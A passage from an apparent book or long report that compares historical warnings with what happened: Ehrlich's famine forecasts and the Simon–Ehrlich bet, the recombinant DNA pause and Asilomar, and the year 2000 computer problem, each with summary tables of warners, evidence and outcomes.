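| Outcome: food chains | Vindicated |
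| Outcome: birds | Vindicated for birds of prey and fish-eating birds, wrong about the robin |
| Outcome: resistance | Vindicated |
| Outcome: human cancer | Unresolved. A large effect on adults is unlikely |
| Outcome: nature poisoned as a whole | Unresolved, because the claim was too vague to test and governments restricted the chemicals |

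## The Population Bomb and the famines it forecast

By controlling malaria with DDT, health workers helped cut Ceylon's death rate from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954, but the birth rate did not fall to match. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich argued that public health programmes had created this imbalance across the poor countries, including Ceylon, and that mass starvation would follow.

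Ehrlich, a Stanford biology professor, had written his doctoral thesis on butterflies. He was highly respected in ecology but had no training in demography or crop science. He wrote the book with his wife Anne, though the publisher insisted on naming a single author.

Many educated people already shared Ehrlich's fear. In 1967 William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, had published *Famine 1975!*, which forecast much the same thing. A sympathetic obituary in Down To Earth, *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, calls his warnings overstated but plausible at the time, and notes that older scientists had given similar ones. *The Population Bomb* sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on American television.

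### What the book forecast

The first edition of *The Population Bomb* said that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The revised edition of 1971 extended the period to the 1970s and 1980s. Both said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The revised edition also said that at least ten million people, mostly children, would starve to death in each year of the 1970s, and called this a "mere handful" compared with the deaths to come before 2000. Ehrlich did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980.

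Famine deaths fell instead. World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people, puts the toll at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and under 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that the world's death rate fell from 12 per thousand in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and that the calories available per person have grown by more than a third since the 1960s. It also says undernourishment fell from 37 per cent of people in developing countries around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024, but the later figure is the UN's estimate for the whole world, so the comparison overstates the decline. By 1980 India had added more than 150 million people and was importing very little grain.

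Famine counts leave out the many people, mostly small children, who die in ordinary years from diseases that a poor diet makes worse. Ehrlich meant his forecast to include these deaths, which nobody can count reliably. In 2009 he suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That averages 5 to 7.5 million a year, still below his minimum for the 1970s.

### The arithmetic and what it left out

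A population's growth rate, leaving migration aside, is its birth rate minus its death rate. With 30 births and 10 deaths per thousand people each year, it grows by 20 per thousand, or 2 per cent. Growth compounds, so the doubling time is shorter than simple addition suggests:

doubling time in years ≈ 70 ÷ annual growth in per cent

A population growing 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. The populations of many poor countries were doubling in 20 to 25 years, and these countries would need twice as much food, housing and medical care in that time just to stay as poor as they were. More than 40 per cent of their people were under 15 and had yet to have children. Ehrlich wrote that food production there had stopped keeping pace with population growth in about 1958. After bad harvests in 1965 and 1966, the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India.

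The forecast was fairly good on population but wrong about food. The world had 3.5 billion people in 1968 and 7 billion by 2011, so the population took 43 years to double, not the predicted 35.

Plant breeders had developed short-stalked wheat and rice that put more of their growth into grain and could take heavy doses of fertiliser without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich knew about these varieties but thought they could gain "only a decade or two" at best. Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat, said when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that the new crops could feed the world for about three decades, and that people had to curb population growth in the meantime. Yet average crop yields worldwide have tripled in six decades, according to Our World in Data (2025).

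Ehrlich also saw no sign that birth rates in poor countries would fall as they had in rich ones. He compared people who welcomed small declines to someone who mistakes a slightly milder December night for the approach of spring. But the world's population growth rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent in the year his book came out, and by 2018 it had halved. In more than half of all countries, women now have too few children to replace the population.

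His third omission was politics. A famine can happen without a fall in food per person. According to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), floods in Bangladesh in 1974 led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation drove prices beyond what the poor could pay, though production did not drop significantly. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not happen in functioning democracies, where voters and a free press punish governments that let people starve. Government policy caused the deadliest famine on record, which killed about 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961. The World Peace Foundation warns that famine deaths have risen again in recent years, including in Sudan, which is at war.

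### Who objected at the time

Donald Bogue, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published "The End of the Population Explosion" in 1967, a year before Ehrlich's book. He expected the population growth rate to fall every year from 1965 and to reach roughly zero by 2000. The rate did fall, but much more slowly than he expected, and the world's population was still growing by more than 1 per cent a year in 2000. Ehrlich acknowledged that some economists at the US Department of Agriculture had also become more hopeful after the good harvest of 1967.

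Barry Commoner, a biologist and leading environmentalist, attacked Ehrlich from the left. In *The Closing Circle* (1971) he blamed pollution mainly on new technology. He argued that coercive population control would fall hardest on the poor, and that social development would bring birth rates down without it.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that shortages tend to ease because people respond to higher prices by using less of a material, looking for new supplies, finding substitutes and recycling. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and any period longer than a year, and he bet that their prices would fall over that period.

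Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Reason puts the fall in price at more than 50 per cent, whereas HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* gives 36 per cent. The figures may differ only in how they treat inflation, because $576 is 58 per cent of $1,000 but about 36 per cent of the 1990 equivalent of $1,000 in 1980.

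Many people took the result as proof that Ehrlich's whole outlook was wrong. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested this by replaying the bet with the same five metals for every possible starting year from 1900. HumanProgress then repeated the exercise, dividing the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. Its second version also left out years when the United States was at war, because the original contract would have lapsed if the country had been at war when the bet ended.

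| Replay of the bet | Number of periods | Share Ehrlich would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 10 years, adjusted for inflation | 99 | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years, adjusted for inflation | 84 | 59.5% |
| HumanProgress, 10 years, relative to wages | 110 | 45.8% |
| HumanProgress, the same without war years | 73 | 30.1% |

The first row is closest to the actual bet. Dividing prices by wages instead measures whether workers can afford more metal, which they can if their pay rises for reasons unrelated to mining. Leaving out war years removes much of the 2000s, because HumanProgress counts the War on Terror as a war, and Ehrlich's side did best in the decade to 2008.

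But the 61.6 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten-year periods overlap. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the period from 1951 to 1961, so a single boom produces a run of wins. The data contain only about ten separate decades. When two other researchers looked at those, Simon won five of them, and all of this is consistent with chance.

*Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as a financial trade and finds that Ehrlich could have expected to win more often than not if he had chosen his metals and amounts carefully, using information available in 1980. On that view, he was unlucky and also chose poorly.

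A single bet should change a reasonable person's view of a forecaster only a little, whether the forecaster wins or loses. Suppose that people with a sound view of scarcity win 60 per cent of such bets and people with a mistaken view win 40 per cent. Someone who thought Ehrlich equally likely to be sound or mistaken should then lower the chance that he was sound from 50 per cent to 40 after he lost his bet. Five losses in a row would lower it to about 12 per cent.

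Another bet from the period had the opposite result. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, writes that the climate modeller James Hansen won $100 from a sceptical colleague when 1990 became the hottest year on record. The colleague said Hansen had been lucky.

Long-run prices are better evidence than the bet. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports an analysis by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, who found that the five metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. This counts against the idea that these metals are about to run out. Lawn (2010) objects in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show only how scarce one resource is relative to others. In any case, metal prices could not test the forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve, which had already failed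 by 1990.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet to Simon in 1995, on 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) lists carbon dioxide, temperature, Asian air pollution and the number of species among them. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak calculated in *Care to Wager Again?* that Simon would have lost by a wide margin. But Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes them as finding that, on the measures Simon suggested instead, such as life expectancy, he would have lost only on skin cancer. The result would therefore have depended on who chose the indicators.

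### The cost of acting on the warning

Near the end of the book, Ehrlich considered that he might be wrong and concluded that his remedies would benefit humanity anyway. This would have been a good argument if the remedies had been harmless, but he had called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

Ehrlich proposed that the United States back the compulsory sterilisation of Indian men with three or more children. He wanted it to send helicopters and surgical instruments, as Demsas (2026) recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. While India's government suspended civil liberties between 1975 and 1977, officials withheld land, licences and other benefits from men until they had the operation. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in a single year, and an official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths.

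India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and foreign governments and foundations were pressing for lower birth rates well before Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. The Los Angeles Times column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) therefore gives him too much of the blame when it credits him with inspiring the global movement. It quotes the journalist Charles Mann on the wider campaign, in which several countries paid health workers according to how many contraceptive devices they inserted. Ehrlich does share responsibility, because he made coercion seem necessary to a large public.

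The link to China's one-child policy is less direct still. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced the policy's scientific case to Song Jian, a missile engineer. On a visit to Europe in 1978, he came across population models from the same school of thought as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resource depletion that Ehrlich had endorsed. Song treated the birth rate like the steering of a missile, as something the government could adjust to reach a target. His group calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. That projection assumed no further decline in births per woman, although the average had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade.

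China introduced its one-child policy in 1980 and kept it until 2015, enforcing it with fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. Demographers still disagree about how many births it prevented, since the birth rate was already falling. Reason notes that on current trends China's population will drop by more than half by 2100.

Ehrlich also praised the Paddock brothers' plan to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. Governments did not adopt the plan. If they had, they might have caused the famine he was predicting, which would then have looked like proof that he was right.

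### Early or wrong?

Ehrlich never accepted that the book had been mistaken in any important way. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book's basic message was "even more important today than it was forty years ago", and he said its worst flaw was that it was too optimistic about the future. The Ehrlichs defended the forecasts as illustrations, argued that warnings like theirs had prompted people to act, and thought many of the disasters might still happen.

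Ehrlich's forecast was wrong even if his warning prompted action, because *The Population Bomb* said that no crash programme could prevent the famines. The new wheat was not a response to the book either, since Borlaug had begun his work in Mexico in 1944 and India was importing the seed by 1966, before the book came out. Nor was the forecast merely early, because it gave a date for the famines and that date passed without them. A new forecast would have needed a new date and a reason why food production would stop keeping up with population.

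The argument over Paul Ehrlich's predictions resumed when he died in March 2026. According to a Los Angeles Times column, the *New York Times* obituary called his predictions "premature", and the columnist asked which ones. Demsas objected to a tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that called him a visionary, saying it should have explained what his vision involved. Critics of warnings about AI have also invoked him.

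The failure of the famine forecast does not refute his broader claim that a growing population puts dangerous strain on the climate and on other species. Several of the trends in his second bet did get worse.

| Entry | The Population Bomb |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Ehrlich in 1968, with a post in biology at Stanford but no training in demography or agronomy, in line with much educated opinion |
| Who opposed | Bogue and some other demographers and economists, Commoner from 1971, and Simon, most prominently from 1980 |
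| Who stood to gain or lose | Ehrlich gained fame and book sales. People in poor countries stood to lose most, from famine if he was right and from coercion if he was wrong |
| Mechanism claimed | Medicine lowers death rates, birth rates stay high, and population outgrows food |
| Evidence at the time | Strong on population growth. Two bad harvests and falling food per person in poor countries, but also promising new crops |
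| Prediction | Hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation in the 1970s, later the 1970s and 1980s, and a higher world death rate, whatever anyone did |
| Response | More money and pressure for population control, some of it coercive. Governments also spread new crop varieties, but not because of the book |
| Outcome | False alarm on famine. The broader claim about strain on the environment is unresolved |

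## Recombinant DNA: a warning from the molecular biologists themselves

The first people to warn about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, were the biologists learning to make it. Unlike Ehrlich, they were specialists in the subject of their warning.

Talbot (1983) explains the basic experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. A restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA only at a particular sequence, opens a plasmid and also cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The cut ends match, so when a researcher mixes the two, some plasmids close up around a piece of frog DNA. The researcher puts these plasmids into living bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The foreign DNA usually makes up less than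 a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

### From a telephone call to a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz was interested in copying the hybrid in *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory near New York, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so altered bacteria that infected a laboratory worker might multiply there, carrying a tumour virus's genes. Berg consulted other colleagues, and that autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

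Many people had already received SV40. Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained the virus. By 1973 the records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, although some cancers take decades to appear.

Soon the technique became easy. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants held one for about half an hour the next morning. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that the method might create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study it. Edward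 Ziff, one of the two researchers, also published a warning in *New Scientist* that October. The Spectator (1973) called this "very, very unusual", and probably unique, for a research worker.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The group feared that *E. coli* would pass the new genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

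Cohen, Boyer and James Watson signed the letter, so the signatories were asking for limits on their own work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so the meeting focused on laboratory safety.

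Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, persuaded many participants to adopt biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This would add to the physical barriers laboratories already had, such as filters and sealed cabinets.

The warning had a weakness, which emerged when Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, asked the panel on plasmids how many of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little experience with them. They were experts in splicing DNA, but most had little training in infectious disease, which they needed to judge whether a bacterium could settle in the gut and spread. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids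 to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb it.

On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued, and that the government might make the rules if they did not. Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later that year, thinks this made them more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The next morning they approved the organisers' draft. Four or five voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen said he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

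In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most recombinant DNA work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. They thought scientists should still put off some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. They also wrote that many of the hazards might turn out to be "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

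### The rules of 1976

The NIH paid for most of this research in the United States, so it could enforce rules by withholding money. The guidelines it issued in June 1976 banned some experiments and set physical and biological containment levels for each of the others.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
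| P3 | Air flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers on leaving, and sealed cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one cell in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have checked by feeding it to animals |

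### Too weak or needless

Some scientists considered these rules far too weak. Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at Caltech, argued that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria apart from those of higher organisms, and that nobody knew what would happen if scientists combined them. Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia University biochemist whose measurements had helped reveal the structure of DNA, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". He thought it especially foolish to use a bacterium that lives in people.

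Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, had told the Asilomar meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the public should take part. In 1976 George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on vision, opposed his university's plan for a P3 laboratory. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

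Watson, by contrast, had told the Asilomar meeting to end the pause without the strict rules that the plasmid panel wanted. Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. Very little had changed. Later events proved Watson right, but he had not yet shown that he was. Cohen complained in 1977 that the public had mistaken a statement of caution for evidence of danger. That year he and a colleague showed that a restriction enzyme can join foreign DNA to a plasmid inside a living bacterium. If such joining also happens in nature, the barrier that Sinsheimer worried about breaching was never complete.

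The rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, built its insulin genes from chemicals. The rules were less strict for synthetic genes than for natural human DNA, and Genentech became the first to produce human insulin with recombinant DNA.

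### Testing the fear

In June 1977 specialists on gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn E. coli K-12 into a dangerous pathogen. In the same year biologists discovered, partly by using recombinant DNA, that animal genes contain long interruptions. Animal cells remove these before making a protein, but bacteria cannot, so most animal genes would not produce a working protein in a bacterium.

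Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn hamsters. It infects mice very easily, and infected mice make antibodies that a blood test can detect. They inserted the complete viral DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into a weakened strain of K-12, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected.

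The team also tested the steps that a real infection would require. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected bare viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at infecting mice. Even so, the average infective dose of injected DNA was only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that swallowed microgram amounts, about a thousand times as much or more, did not become infected.

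In one less reassuring result, a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end could cause polyoma infection in mice when the team injected it, but not when they fed it to them. A single copy loses its circular form when spliced into other DNA, but two joined copies contain a complete circle that an animal cell can cut out.

Susan Wright, a historian of science who wrote *Molecular Politics*, objects to how the NIH chose and presented the tests. According to Grist, an environmental news site, the scientists who planned them rejected known pathogens partly because a bad result would hold up research, and one called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that no major journal published these results. The claim about journals is hard to reconcile with the hamster tumour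 tests that the team published in *Science* in September 1979. But Wright's main point is fair, since an experiment with a weakened strain gives little evidence about a vigorous one.

The NIH relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, three months before *Science* published the first polyoma results, so this first relaxation rested more on the bacteriologists' arguments than on those results. The NIH then revised the rules about every three months, usually to lower the containment level or exempt more experiments. None of the sixteen bills on recombinant DNA that came before Congress in 1977 became law.

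### What the outcome shows

Accidents did not become more common once the rules were relaxed. They should have if containment had been preventing them, as supporters of the pause might say. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Today many standard plasmids contain pieces of SV40 DNA, and laboratories routinely grow them in *E. coli*.

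This evidence comes mainly from K-12, which survives poorly in the gut, so the choice of strain may have protected people. But scientists had already been using K-12 for decades before the warning because it was convenient. The warning led to the weakened strains and the sealed laboratories, and most of the work turned out not to need them.

The general claim that adding a gene can make a microbe more dangerous was correct. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a mouse gene to mousepox and that the altered virus killed many vaccinated mice. Like the experiments deferred at Asilomar, such experiments start with a pathogen. Rules still restrict such work, so its safety record cannot show that the danger was imaginary.

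For most of the experiments, then, the warning was a false alarm by the definition used here, though the biologists who issued it had claimed only that harm was possible and had asked for the research that could prove them wrong. Researchers answered their question in about five years with fairly cheap experiments. This was possible because they could start with a weakened bacterium in a sealed laboratory, where a bad result would have harmed only mice.

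### Later pauses

The 1974 pause had several advantages. It covered two kinds of experiment that few laboratories could do, and scientists planned a meeting to decide when it would end. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers also paused experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

*Trust in Science* compares Asilomar with the debate over CRISPR, a cheaper and more precise way to edit genes, in which scientists again published a call for restraint and then held a larger conference. The restraint did not hold, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Berg wrote in 2008 that a new Asilomar would be harder to arrange because many more scientists now worked for companies. The recent calls by AI developers to slow down have also come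 from companies.

About 300 people, including ethicists and social scientists, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Some praised the original meeting as a model of responsibility. Others said that a small group of specialists had reduced a large public question to laboratory safety and so kept control of it. Fredrickson's account of the lawyers' evening gives the second group some support, but the scientists also gave up experiments they wanted to do. Historians have also looked beyond the United States. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about 80 people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards after Berg's lecture.

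### Mirror bacteria

The anniversary meeting also discussed a newer warning, about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has built one, but chemists can already make some mirror proteins, and a few groups had hoped to make a whole mirror cell.

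In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a cell could be extremely dangerous. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards making one and stopped. Immune defences recognise and break down microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could therefore spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it.

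The authors argued that a mirror bacterium could survive even though most of its food would have the wrong handedness, because some nutrients have no handedness and engineers could enable the cell to use ordinary sugars. They thought that building one would take at least ten years, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They did not object to work on mirror molecules, which might be useful as long-lasting drugs.

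Adamala and her colleagues, unlike the panel at Asilomar, included specialists in immunity, ecology and infectious disease. But researchers cannot test the fear of mirror bacteria the way Rowe and Martin tested the fear of recombinant DNA, since a mirror bacterium strong enough for a realistic test might also be strong enough to escape. They can test parts of the argument, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. The warning is unresolved, and if nobody ever builds the organism, those partial tests may be the only evidence.

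| Entry | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Pollack in 1971, Singer and Söll in 1973, Berg and ten co-signatories in 1974. All were insiders on the technique, but most had little training in infectious disease |
| Who opposed | Watson, Cohen and Anderson thought the rules excessive. Sinsheimer, Chargaff and Wald thought them too weak |
| Who stood to gain or lose | The warners risked delay to their own research. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, and Boyer helped to found Genentech |
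| Mechanism claimed | Gut bacteria carrying genes for tumours, toxins or drug resistance escape, multiply in people and pass the genes on |
| Evidence at the time | SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* was known to exchange genes. No experiment had tested the hazard |
| Prediction | Some hybrid molecules "could prove biologically hazardous", with no date or probability |
| Response | Voluntary pause in 1974–75, US guidelines in 1976, risk experiments, and looser rules from December 1978 |
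| Outcome | False alarm for most experiments, including tumour-virus DNA in K-12. Unresolved for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which rules still restrict |

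## The year 2000 computer problem

The programmers who warned about the year 2000 problem, often called Y2K or the millennium bug, were pointing out a flaw in their own profession's work, much as the molecular biologists had done. Unlike the biologists, they knew when the trouble would peak, on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about why.

### The fault

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed that the first two were 19. To work out someone's age, such a program subtracted the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1955, it calculated:

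- in 1999: 99 − 55 = 44
- in 2000: 00 − 55 = −55

A program that stored years as two digits would calculate the age in 2000 of someone born in 1955 as 00 minus 55, or −55, when the correct answer was 45. Some programs would stop when they reached a negative age. Others would drop the minus sign and continue as though the person were 55, and the error might go unnoticed. Programs that compared dates had the same problem, since a card that expired in "00" seemed to have expired long before "99".

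Storing years as two digits once made sense because memory was very expensive. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* estimates that this saved about 1 per cent of data space. Programmers also assumed that companies would replace the programs well before 2000, but many companies kept them.

The most thorough repair was to rewrite every year with four digits. A cheaper repair, called windowing, made the program read the years 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029 and the rest as 1930 to 1999, so the sum above became 2000 − 1955 = 45. The cheapest was to set the computer's clock back some years, which only postponed the problem.

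### Two warnings

Bob Bemer, an American programmer who helped create COBOL, the language in which much of the faulty code was written, usually gets credit for the first warning. Time's *The History And The Hype* dates that warning to a 1971 article. But *What's the Date?* (1971), which the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* attributes to him, is mainly about whether to write the year, month or day first. It advises "extreme caution" with two-digit years in mechanical processing and never mentions the year 2000. Bemer returned to the subject in 1979 in *Interface Age*, a magazine with many more readers, and was ridiculed.

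Peter de Jager, a Canadian who joined IBM in 1977, told the magazine Computable that everyone in computing knew about the problem but hardly anyone publicised it. Managers were harder to convince. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His boss, the head of computer security, warned that the bank could use the system for at most four years before it had to start ripping it out. Senior managers replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. His boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

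In September 1993, de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade newspaper *Computerworld*. He compared his profession to a driver who sees a crash coming. Despite the title, he predicted billions of dollars in programming costs and a loss of public trust in computers, not the collapse of society.

Others warned of "the end of the world as we know it", which believers abbreviated to TEOTWAWKI. Gary North, an American Christian writer with no background in computing, ran a popular website on the subject and thought it was already too late to repair enough of the code. A minority of the public stored water and tinned food. This warning was easy to merge with de Jager's, and he sometimes helped people to do so. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, de Jager (1997) asked readers to imagine every unrepaired program in the world stopping at the same time, with no air traffic, no lights and no goods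 in the shops.

Many forecasts fell between the two. The economist Yardeni said in his online book *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) that a slump was possible. MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999) predicted "a few pretty bad situations" but no catastrophe. Anderson, a computer security specialist at Cambridge, gave his university rough odds in July 1998: 5 per cent for serious national disruption, 15 per cent for local disruption, 60 per cent for indirect harm from failures abroad, and 20 per cent for no measurable damage to the economy. He had already bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly as a precaution.

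### Who paid and who profited

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected estimates of the cost in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | United States | $134 billion |
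| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

These figures are rough. Many organisations estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code, and some of the money went to new equipment they would have needed soon anyway.

Gartner estimated the size of the problem and also sold advice on it. Programmers, consultants and equipment makers gained from the repairs. Bemer came out of retirement to sell a repair product, according to *Programming Paradigms* in Dr. Dobb's, and de Jager made his living as a speaker and adviser on the bug. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but Bemer had been complaining about two-digit years for decades before there was any money in fixing them.

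### What failed

The Senate committee listed several hundred failures around the world. They included the loss of data from an American spy satellite's ground station, a one-day delay to $50 million of payments under Medicare, the US health programme for older people, and the shutdown of 800 slot machines in Delaware. An English registry office recorded births as having happened in 1900, Ikea's system rejected store cards as expired, and several hospitals had trouble with dialysis machines. Some repairs also did harm, as when updated software filled part of the Milwaukee telephone directory with errors.

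The committee took the reports from sources it considered reliable but could not verify each one or confirm that the date change had caused it. It probably missed others, since companies had no reason to publicize their mistakes. Australia, Britain and Germany were among 32 countries that reported no incidents to the official international centre, although news services had found some in those countries.

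Most of the failures were nuisances, and the committee found that none had caused serious disruption. It disbanded on 29 February 2000, before one of the worst failures was discovered. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, used the mother's age to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy. It had been getting ages wrong since January, but staff did not notice until May. More than 150 women received wrong results. Four women wrongly told their risk was low gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome.

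### Was the money wasted?

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in newspaper columns before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepts that repairs prevented some minor problems but concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have used "fix on failure", repairing systems only after they went wrong.

His main evidence is that countries and firms that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. None of these places suffered serious disruption. American officials had also worried about small businesses, many of which had made no preparations, but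 few reported trouble.

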